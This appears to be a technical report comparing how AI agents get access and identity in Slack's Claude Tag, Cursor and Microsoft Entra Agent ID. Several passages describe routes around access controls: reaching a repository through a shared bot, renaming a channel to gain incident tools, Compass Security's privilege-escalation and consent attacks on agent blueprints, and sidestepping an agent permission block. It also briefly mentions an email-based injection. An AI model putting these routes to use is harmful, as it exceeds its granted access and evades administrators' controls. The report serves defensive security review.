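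In Slack itself, Claude works much like any other bot. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag*, based on tests in a live workspace, lists bot scopes for reading and posting in its channels and for searching and joining public channels. Claude can't search private channels.

### Names and records

The warehouse's log records the query under Claude's account, not Ben's. On GitHub, code changes appear under the name of the Claude GitHub App, with a link to the Slack thread they came from. Anthropic keeps a separate log for administrators that records who requested each task, so an investigator who starts from the warehouse's log needs Anthropic's log to learn that Ben requested the query.

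According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* (July 2026), anyone in the channel can redirect Claude by replying in the thread, and anyone in the channel can open a full record of the session, including every tool Claude used. This record may reveal much more than a short answer does.

Claude also keeps notes, which follow places and not people, as Anthropic explains:

| Where Claude is working | Notes it reads | Where it can save notes |
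|---|---|---|
| Public channel | that channel's and the workspace's | that channel's or the workspace's |
| Private channel | that channel's and the workspace's | that channel's only |
| One-to-one direct message | that conversation's | that conversation's |

What Claude learns in #launch should therefore not appear in #general. If #launch had been public for its first month, though, any workspace notes from that month would stay available everywhere after the channel became private. An owner of the company's Claude organization would have to delete them.

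Anyone in a channel can change the channel's notes by telling Claude what to remember. By default, members who belong to the company's Claude organization can also edit the channel's standing instructions. Neither kind of change gives Claude new credentials. Administrators can also write instructions, but Anthropic warns them not to rely on instructions to block actions, because the model may not follow them.

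### Access bundles at three levels

An administrator groups credentials, code repositories and instructions into a named set called an access bundle. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* describes three levels, called "scopes", at which a bundle can apply. These are unrelated to the scopes on a Slack token.

| Level | Where the bundle applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | every connected workspace and channel | the help-desk system |
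| Workspace | every channel in one workspace | a read-only key for the warehouse |
| Channel | one channel | the `billing` repository and a warehouse key that can also write |

In #launch, Claude gets the bundles from all three levels. It then has two keys for the warehouse and uses the one from the narrowest level, which gives it write access. If the warehouse rejects that key, Claude does not try the other.

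Lower levels add to what they inherit. An administrator can give #launch a key with fewer permissions for a system already connected at the workspace level, but cannot remove an inherited repository from that channel alone. Anything set at the organization or workspace level must therefore suit every ordinary channel below it.

The defaults make it easy to give Claude wider access than intended. A new bundle applies nowhere until an administrator assigns it somewhere. But when an administrator adds the first credential for a service from the general list of connectors, Claude can use it in every workspace and channel as soon as it is saved. An administrator who connects the warehouse this way for #launch also lets Claude use it in #general.

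Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as `inc-*` for incidents. Claude automatically joins new public channels that match and has the bundle's access there. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can make it match the pattern. If Ben can create public channels, he could name one `inc-test` and get the incident team's tools.

### When Ben cannot open the repository

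Suppose Ben can't open the `billing` repository on GitHub. If he asks Claude in #launch to read it, GitHub receives the request from the Claude GitHub App, which has permission to read the repository, and Claude posts what it finds.

By design, Claude can do the same things for everyone in a channel. Anthropic states that a member can ask Claude to read a repository that the member cannot open. Claude acts under its own identity in #launch, so Ben's GitHub permissions don't affect what it can read.

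Anthropic suggests that administrators can match a channel's access to its least-privileged member. In full, the rule is:

access(Claude in the channel) ⊆ access(member), for each member

Suppose #launch also includes Cleo, an engineer who works on billing:

| Member | Warehouse | `billing` repository | `website` repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes |

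Ben and Cleo can each open something the other cannot, so neither is the least privileged. The rule leaves Claude with only the `website` repository, which all three can open. If the company adds a designer who cannot open `website`, Claude should lose access to it too. Claude Tag doesn't check any of this, so an administrator has to compare the lists again whenever someone joins.

Following the rule also defeats much of Claude's purpose. Ben could no longer ask it about billing code, nor could Cleo ask it for sign-up figures. Anthropic writes in the same article that the teams that benefit most give Claude "generous access from the start". A company can't fully follow both pieces of advice unless everyone in a channel already has broad access.

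For a public channel, the rule has to cover everyone who could join. Suppose the company attaches the `billing` repository to the public channel #engineering. Ben can join, ask his question and leave. Nobody has to approve his access, because the channel's join policy now controls access to the repository. His question stays visible in the channel, which might discourage him from asking but doesn't stop him from getting the answer. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

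The design has a security advantage over an assistant that uses Ana's token. A malicious message could make that assistant search #payroll, but Claude in #launch has no access to that channel, whatever the message contains and whoever started the task. Deleting a bundle also removes its credentials everywhere at once, though running sessions may keep them briefly.

### Guests and other companies

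An administrator can let Claude answer in channels with guests. Under the "Channel only" setting, Claude inherits nothing from the workspace or the organization and has only what someone attached directly to that channel. It also can't search the workspace or read other channels, because its answers could include messages the guests aren't allowed to see. This restriction enforces part of the audience condition for Slack messages.

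Outside systems get less protection, because a guest can have Claude use any connector attached directly to the channel. According to Anthropic, the same applies in a channel shared with another company, even if an administrator attached the bundle before the company shared the channel. If the example company shared #launch with a supplier and allowed Claude to answer there, the supplier's staff could ask it to read the `billing` repository.

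### Direct messages and personal connectors

In a one-to-one direct message, Claude normally uses the person's own Claude account and the tools connected to it, because it is clear whose access to use. Ana can ask for help with her email there without giving #launch access to her mailbox. In a group direct message, Claude uses its own accounts and the workspace's bundles, much as it does in a channel.

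Employees who haven't connected a Claude account are an exception. For up to seven days, and within a spending limit, Claude answers their direct messages using its own accounts and the same bundles it could use in a new channel the employee created. Ben could therefore query anything connected for the whole workspace without colleagues seeing the question.

The rule for personal connectors in channels has changed. In July 2026 they worked only in direct messages. By December people could also use them in channels, but only for their own requests. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks in a channel for a free half hour on their calendar. Claude sends a prompt that only that person can see, and they choose one of three answers:

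- **Allow** lets Claude use the connector and post the result, unless a check finds sensitive content.
- **Allow with review** shows the person every result before Claude posts it.
- **Don't allow** stops this request from using the connector.

People can save either form of approval for later tasks. If Ben replies to Ana's task, his request runs with the channel's access and can't use her connector. Scheduled tasks can't use her connector either.

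The check for sensitive content looks for material such as salaries, passwords and health information. It doesn't test whether other people in the channel are allowed to read the source, so it doesn't enforce the audience condition. If Ana chooses "Allow", Claude could post details from a document that Ben isn't allowed to open, as long as nothing in them looks sensitive. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require review of every result, but no plan has a setting that turns off personal connectors in channels.

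### What Tenable and Oasis criticized

Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) compares the design to older deployment bots, which also use one credential for everyone. Slack's GitHub app instead uses the GitHub token of whoever types the command, so it would refuse Ben. Tenable sells security products and is a partner of Anthropic.

Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic explained the access model within hours and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. The dispute is about whether the access rules are safe enough, and neither company describes a flaw that let someone bypass them.

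Dern (2026) puts the objection more sharply in *Claude Tag*. Dern works in product marketing at Oasis, which sells software for managing the accounts of programs and agents. In Dern's example, a marketer joins a private channel for a product launch and asks Claude for figures from a warehouse she has never had permission to use. She gets them without an access request or approval. After the launch, the channel goes quiet, but the credentials and her membership remain active.

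Dern concludes that "a Slack invite is now an access grant," while Tenable writes that channel invitations give nobody new permissions. Tenable is right in the narrow sense that Ben's own GitHub account gains no permissions when he joins #launch. But he can now read the repository's contents through Claude, which GitHub's permissions were supposed to prevent. Tenable itself advises companies to review channel membership as they would any other access decision.

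Such a review is difficult because employees don't treat channel membership as a way of granting access. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that people join channels for convenience or to follow what is happening. A member of #launch who adds a colleague is probably thinking about the conversation and may not know which systems Claude can use there. Without Claude Tag, someone responsible for the repository would have decided whether to give the colleague access.

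Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can limit Claude to people with certain roles. If her role did not allow Claude, this would stop Dern's marketer from using it, but in every channel. Administrators cannot set a separate list of permitted users for #launch. People without a permitted role can still read the answers Claude gives to others.

Tenable also found that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag used the sign-in of the administrator who had connected them. If an administrator uses a personal login, everyone in the channel has a way to read that administrator's files. Anthropic promises in its article that a shared channel can "never become a side door into someone's private documents", but this is true only if the administrator signs in with an account made for Claude, as Anthropic's current instructions recommend.

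### Checking the person who asks

In June 2026 Anthropic announced plans for two additions. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. The other would check the user's own permissions as well as the channel's:

allowed = access(Claude in the channel) ∩ access(person asking)

With this check, Ben could not use Claude to read the `billing` repository, even in #launch, but Cleo could, so the administrator would not have to remove access for everyone. Anthropic's documentation from early December still states that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked", so the check was not yet in place. Personal connectors can't replace it, because they only add a person's access to the channel's.

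Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build, already checks users individually. According to a reply in the forum thread *Slack Bot linking issues*, its Slack agent used to run entirely on behalf of the person who mentioned it, with that person's GitHub credentials. Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*, dated 7 December 2026, describes a mixture of the two approaches for Slack, Teams and several other services. The agent runs under a team-owned service account but uses the authorization of whoever is steering it at the time.

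If Ana starts a task and Cleo takes over, the agent switches to Cleo's authorization. It sends approval requests to Cleo privately, credits the code to her and charges the work to her. Ana's personal files and passwords are never on the machine where the agent runs. Ben cannot view or steer the agent because he doesn't have his own access to the repository, which Cursor requires of each person.

| | Claude Tag in a channel | Cursor / Grok Build |
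|---|---|---|
| Whose access applies | the channel's | that of the person steering |
| Can Ben have it read `billing`? | yes, if the channel has the repository | no |
| Name on code changes | Claude's | the name of the person steering |
| Scheduled work | the channel's access | a service account's team credentials |

Cursor's rule suits programming, where most people who direct the agent should already have access to the code. It would be less useful to a marketer with a harmless question about how a feature works. The rule also doesn't determine who may see the result. If Cleo's agent quotes billing code in a Slack thread, Ben can read the message even though he can't steer the agent.

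The rule has exceptions. Automations still use team credentials, so no individual's rights limit them. The agent also falls back to a personal account in some cases, such as when someone runs it on their own machine.

### Permissions and approval in Slack Code

Slack (2026) announced Slack Code on 20 August. It lets an agent create a temporary "code channel" from an existing conversation, where people can follow a longer task and review the results. At launch, it supported several companies' agents, including Claude and GitHub Copilot.

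Code channels can be public or private, and a private one is open to members of the conversation it came from. Slack says people in a code channel can add others, including more agents. Anyone added can see the work and direct it.

Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* says that agents inherit Slack's permissions and administrator controls, with no new "identities to manage". That is true of Slack conversations, but Slack's permissions don't control which repositories an agent can open. For Claude Tag, an administrator still has to set up service accounts and bundles, which determine whether a user can get at the billing code, for example.

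Slack promises on its product page that "Nothing ships without your sign-off", but Slack and Salesforce describe the approver differently. According to Salesforce, an expert signs off on high-stakes steps such as releasing code to customers. According to Slack's help page, everyone involved can sign off on an agent's output. In *Slack Code* (Hernandez, 2026), actions that need extra credentials are left to the agent and "authorized teammates".

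A company that wants Cleo to approve every change to billing code should therefore require her review in GitHub before anyone can merge the change. If it relies on approval in Slack, Ben might approve code he cannot judge. Human approval may also be temporary. In *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026), Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that a person still approves every merge but that changes might go through automatically within a year.

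## Agent accounts in Microsoft Entra and Teams

Microsoft gives each agent an identity in Entra, the directory that also lists a company's employees, and the agent keeps that identity wherever it works. An agent can also have a user account, with a mailbox, a place in the organization chart and membership in Teams channels. Claude Tag's access, by contrast, depends on the Slack channel where someone calls it.

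Microsoft's scheme, Entra Agent ID, became generally available in April 2026, according to devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's release note.

### The four parts of Entra Agent ID

Where an ordinary app has an application object and service principals, an agent can have four kinds of record:

| Part | What it does | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | holds the credentials and settings for one kind of agent | application object |
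| Blueprint principal | represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates agents there | service principal |
| Agent identity | holds one agent's permissions | a service principal without credentials |
| Agent's user account (optional) | lets the agent have a mailbox and appear in Teams | an employee's account |

In Microsoft's example, several regional teams use a sales assistant. Each team's agent has its own identity, but all of them come from one blueprint, so an administrator can disable every sales assistant, or revoke a permission from all of them, in one step.

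An agent identity works only in the tenant where the blueprint principal created it. But the blueprint can serve many tenants, so a vendor can sell one kind of agent to many companies.

The user account exists because a service principal cannot have a mailbox, join a Teams chat as a participant or hold a Microsoft 365 license, as Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users* explains. Each account belongs permanently to one agent identity. Microsoft does not let the account have a password or passkey, so nobody can sign in to it as they would to an employee's account.

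An administrator can grant permissions directly to an agent identity or let it inherit them. Inheritance has two conditions:

inherited permissions = what the blueprint lets its agents inherit ∩ what an administrator granted to the blueprint principal

The security firm Compass Security tested the scheme and reported in June 2026 that inherited permissions do not appear in the agent identity's own record. An administrator who checks only that record may conclude that an agent has no access when it has a great deal.

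### Three ways to get a token

Whatever the agent is going to do, its blueprint first asks Entra for an exchange token, which Microsoft labels T1. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* shows the request, simplified here:

```
client_id=<blueprint>
fmi_path=<agent identity>
client_assertion=<the blueprint's credential>
grant_type=client_credentials
```

The `fmi_path` value selects the agent. T1 doesn't grant access to data by itself, but the agent identity can exchange it for a token that does.

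When an agent acts as itself, its agent identity sends T1 to Entra and requests access to a service such as Microsoft Graph. Entra checks that T1 came from that agent's own blueprint and then issues an access token, according to Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*. Only the agent's application permissions limit what it can do.

**Acting for a signed-in person.** This takes one more ingredient, a token from the person:

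1. Ana signs in to a client app, such as a chat window, and the app receives a token addressed to the blueprint.
2. The app passes Ana's token to the agent's server.
3. The blueprint gets T1.
4. The agent identity sends T1 and Ana's token together, and Entra returns a token for Graph.

The agent can then do only what both Ana's rights and its own delegated permissions allow. It can also receive a refresh token, which lets it keep working after Ana has left her desk.

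An agent can **act through its own user account** without anyone signing in. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* describes how the agent identity exchanges T1 for a second token, T2, then sends both with the account's username. The delegated permissions granted to the agent identity and the account's own access limit what the agent can do.

The final tokens differ in their subject, the identity whose access applies, but the actor is the agent identity every time. Microsoft lists the fields:

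| Field in the token | As itself | For Ana | Through its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `oid` (subject) | agent identity | Ana | agent's user account |
| `appid` (actor) | agent identity | agent identity | agent identity |
| `idtyp` (type of subject) | `app` | `user` | `user` |
| Permissions in | `roles` | `scp` | `scp` |

Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, who work in identity security, ran all three exchanges in a test tenant and found the same pattern of subjects and actors.

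A service that checks only `idtyp` cannot distinguish Ana from an agent's account, since both count as users. It must also check the `xms_sub_fct` field, which includes the value 13 when the subject is an agent's account. A payment system that requires human approval needs this second check.

Microsoft gives conflicting instructions on consent. *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* describes a link Ana can use to let an agent act for her. But a documentation change in August 2026, recorded in *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), states that attempts to consent this way fail with an error and that administrators must authorize the permissions in advance. The newer statement is more specific and gives the error code, so developers should plan to get an administrator's approval.

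### Summarizing a private channel

Suppose the example company rebuilds Recap as an agent. Every Friday it should read the private channel #payroll and post a summary there.

| | As itself | For Ana | Through its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Recap needs | permission to read the channel as an app, which Microsoft's list blocks for agents | delegated permissions to read and send channel messages, and Ana's sign-in | the same delegated permissions, a license that includes Teams, and membership in #payroll |
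| Author that colleagues see | a bot, which the company has to add | Ana | Recap |
| Subject in Entra's records | Recap's agent identity | Ana | Recap's user account |
| Actor in Entra's records | Recap's agent identity | Recap's agent identity | Recap's agent identity |

The first option fails because Microsoft blocks agents from holding either `ChannelMessage.Read.All` or the resource-specific `ChannelMessage.Read.Group`, so Recap can't read the channel's messages as an agent. An ordinary Teams app can hold either permission. A developer who wants Recap to read #payroll under its own identity can therefore avoid the restriction by registering it as an ordinary Teams app instead of an agent.

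The block seems to apply mainly to agents acting as themselves. `Calendars.Read` is on the same list, yet Microsoft recommends delegated calendar access for an agent that schedules one person's meetings. A developer should still test whether an agent can receive the delegated permission for channel messages before building on either of the other options.

If Recap acts for Ana, her colleagues in the channel see a summary that she appears to have written. Entra's sign-in log, however, identifies the agent as the actor. It also includes the blueprint's ID, so an administrator can find every sign-in by agents of the same kind.

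Giving Recap its own account solves the authorship problem but takes more preparation. An administrator has to create and license the account and approve delegated permissions for it. In its project notes, Microsoft recommends limiting that approval to the one account. Somebody then has to add Recap to the team, which also gives it access to the team's standard channels, before adding it to #payroll.

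The token for this third option identifies Recap's account and agent identity, but not the person who gave Recap the task. If Ben asks Recap a question in a chat, the developer has to record separately that the request came from Ben.

### What Compass Security tested

Microsoft states that agents can hold only lower-privileged roles in Entra. It rules out custom roles and roles such as Global Administrator. But its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, which are powerful by most standards. Compass pointed out that another permitted role, Windows 365 Administrator, can manage security groups. Compass also found no restrictions on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where an agent could even be an Owner.

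Compass then tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 may be harmless, but Compass classified six of the allowed Graph application permissions as dangerous. For example, Entra refused `Application.ReadWrite.All` but accepted `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which still lets an agent add a credential to another app and then use that app's access.

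Compass also tested who can take control of an agent. Of roughly 460 attempts with different roles and permissions, only 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners could perform every tested action on their blueprints, as could people with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. In one demonstration, Compass showed what this could mean:

1. An attacker takes over the account of an employee who owns a blueprint.
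2. The attacker adds a new secret to the blueprint.
3. With that secret, the attacker gets a token for one of its agents, which has permission to assign roles.
4. The agent makes the employee's account a Global Administrator.

The attack works only if an administrator has already given the agent that permission. This is a realistic mistake because the administrator may examine the agent carefully without checking who owns its blueprint.

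The second demonstration began with a consent link to an attacker's blueprint. Once an administrator in the victim's tenant approved it, the attacker could create an agent there that inherited the approved permissions. Every blueprint principal Compass examined could create agents, even if the portal showed no such permission.

Compass spent about two weeks on the research and did not consider Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules for sign-ins, which might have stopped some of these steps.

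Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply. It added Security Reader to its list of permitted roles after Compass noticed the omission. The list still includes AI Administrator, one of the roles that gave Compass full control over blueprints. An agent with that role might be able to take over other agents, though Compass did not report testing this.

Microsoft fixed an earlier problem with the Agent ID Administrator role, which was supposed to cover only agents. The security company Silverfort had found that the role let its holders take ownership of any service principal in the tenant, according to infosecge's *When an "Agent-Only" Admin Role Isn't*.

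### Why a stolen blueprint credential reaches every agent

Agent identities have no credentials of their own, so Entra relies on the blueprint to prove who they are. Someone who steals the blueprint's credential can act as any agent made from that blueprint by putting the agent in the `fmi_path` field and receiving a T1 for it. The thief can also use the agents' user accounts, because the token exchange for those accounts needs no human sign-in.

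On-behalf-of access is better protected. To act for Ana, the thief would also need a token from her that is addressed to the blueprint, or a refresh token that an agent had stored along with the blueprint's credential.

If someone stole the credential for a vendor's blueprint, the damage could spread to many companies. The vendor keeps the credential in its own tenant, but it also works for the blueprint principals in customers' tenants. The theft would resemble the one at Salesloft.

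Microsoft advises against using client secrets in production and prefers managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and replaces automatically. It also recommends separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams, so that one stolen credential doesn't expose all of them. The example company could give Recap its own blueprint for the same reason, even if the company's other agents use similar code.

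### Owners, sponsors and managers

An owner has technical control over an agent, while a sponsor is the person or group accountable for it. An agent's user account can also have a manager, who appears above it in the organization chart. Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity or a blueprint, but owners and managers are optional.

Microsoft lets sponsors disable or delete an agent identity and change its sponsors. Sponsors cannot extend what the agent does themselves, but they can request more access for it, which someone else may have to approve. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records a September 2026 clarification that sponsors cannot re-enable or restore an agent. If Ana disables Recap by mistake, she needs an owner or an administrator to bring it back.

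Requiring a sponsor does not guarantee that anyone is monitoring the agent. In Compass's consent attack, the attacker needed only a valid username from the victim's tenant to fill in the sponsor field. Guests can also be sponsors, so the contractor in #project-x could be accountable for a company agent.

When a sponsor leaves, an automated workflow can transfer sponsorship to their manager. Microsoft also lets administrators grant access for a limited period and notifies the sponsor before that access expires. In Slack, administrators have to find leftover bots themselves.

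### Conditional Access and removal

Conditional Access lets a company set conditions that Entra checks before it issues a token. A rule can apply to one agent, to everything made from a blueprint, or to agents that Microsoft considers risky. For example, the company could block Recap if its behavior suddenly changed.

Companies often require employees to confirm a sign-in on their phones. Agents have no phones, and according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, their accounts are exempt from this requirement. Protecting the blueprint's credential therefore matters more than any rule about how the account signs in.

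In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced previews of Conditional Access templates and temporary privileges for agents. An agent that needs an administrator's role for one task would no longer have to hold it permanently.

Deleting an agent identity also deletes its user account. The deleted account still counts toward the tenant's limit on directory objects for about two months, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). The default limit is 300,000 objects for a tenant with a verified domain. A large company therefore can't create an account for every short conversation and delete it afterwards.

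### What Agent 365 adds

Entra supplies the identities, and Agent 365 is Microsoft's product for managing the agents that use them. Microsoft released it on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It includes a registry of a company's agents. It also has tools to restrict what those agents do with sensitive data.

By November, organizations had registered more than 50 million agents, according to Microsoft (2026). The company also began automatically giving Entra identities to connected agents from other platforms, including Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December. The feature puts the agents in one inventory, but the available controls vary by platform.

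Microsoft released Agent 365 in May, but its coverage of agents with their own user accounts was still in preview. Microsoft's guide to how these agents access content still describes a preview.

Some features cost nothing extra. Microsoft (2026) set out the terms in July:

| | Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription | Needs an Agent 365 license |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and inventory | agent identities and the registry | syncing agents from other platforms |
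| Control | blocking, deleting and reassigning agents | Conditional Access and automated lifecycle rules |
| Security | blocking unapproved agents on employees' computers | threat detection and data loss prevention |

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, or comes with the $99 Microsoft 365 E7 package. Large companies must already have Microsoft 365 E5 or equivalent security products, while small ones need Business Premium. Microsoft charges for Agent 365 per person, not per agent, but an agent's user account still needs an ordinary Microsoft 365 license to use Teams.

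The price depends on whose access the agent uses. If all 100 staff let an agent act for them, the company needs 100 Agent 365 licenses, or $1,500 a month. If the agent has its own account, Microsoft's answer on whom to license mentions only the agent's owner, sponsor or manager, so one $15 license might be enough. But elsewhere in the same document, Microsoft requires a license for everyone who interacts with an agent that uses the paid features. A company should ask Microsoft which rule applies before choosing an agent's identity to save money.

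### What a user account gains over a bot

For a weekly summary, an ordinary Teams bot with resource-specific consent is enough. A user account would add a license and a wider set of possible permissions without much benefit.

The account is useful when an agent works outside Teams. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that works as a sales representative and answers customers' emails from its own mailbox. Colleagues can find the agent in the address book, share a document with it and mention it in a comment. It can also use services that accept only user accounts. A bot would need a separate integration for much of this.

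A mailbox also makes the agent easier to attack. In EchoLeak, Copilot read the hostile email only after a user asked it a question. An agent that answers email may read such a message as soon as it arrives, and it can reply to the attacker without anyone clicking a link.

### Access that accumulates through groups

An agent's account can belong to groups, including dynamic groups, whose members Entra selects by rule. For example, the company might have a dynamic group for everyone whose department is Finance. If an administrator enters "Finance" in Recap's profile to place it correctly in the organization chart, Entra adds Recap to the group. Recap can then reach every team and file shared with the group, even though nobody has seen a consent screen or decided that a payroll summarizer needs the company's financial records.

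The account can also gain access in smaller ways, such as when employees share files with Recap or forward it emails. Microsoft calls this kind of access "persistent, accumulative", in contrast to on-behalf-of access, which lasts for one request. Removing Recap from #payroll would not revoke its access to files that somebody had shared with it directly.

Microsoft starts agents' accounts with permissions similar to a guest's and bars them from groups that confer administrator roles. Delegated permissions still limit an agent's access after it joins a group. If Recap's token covers only channel messages, membership in the finance group lets it read that group's channels but not its files. Narrow permissions are therefore the best protection against an overlooked group rule.

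They don't protect the people whose messages Recap is supposed to read. Microsoft warns that anyone who can talk to such an agent may receive answers based on everything it can access. If Ben asks Recap about raises, it can answer from #payroll, just as Guide could in Slack. Microsoft's own sales agent filters out unrelated customer data before it reaches the model, but Microsoft does not enforce such filtering in other companies' agents. It provides information such as sensitivity labels and leaves the developer to act on it.

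An administrator can reduce the risk by excluding agents' accounts from dynamic groups and setting their access to expire. The company could also use two agents with separate accounts, one for payroll staff and one for everyone else. Ben could then ask the second agent anything without reaching #payroll, as long as nobody shared payroll material with it.
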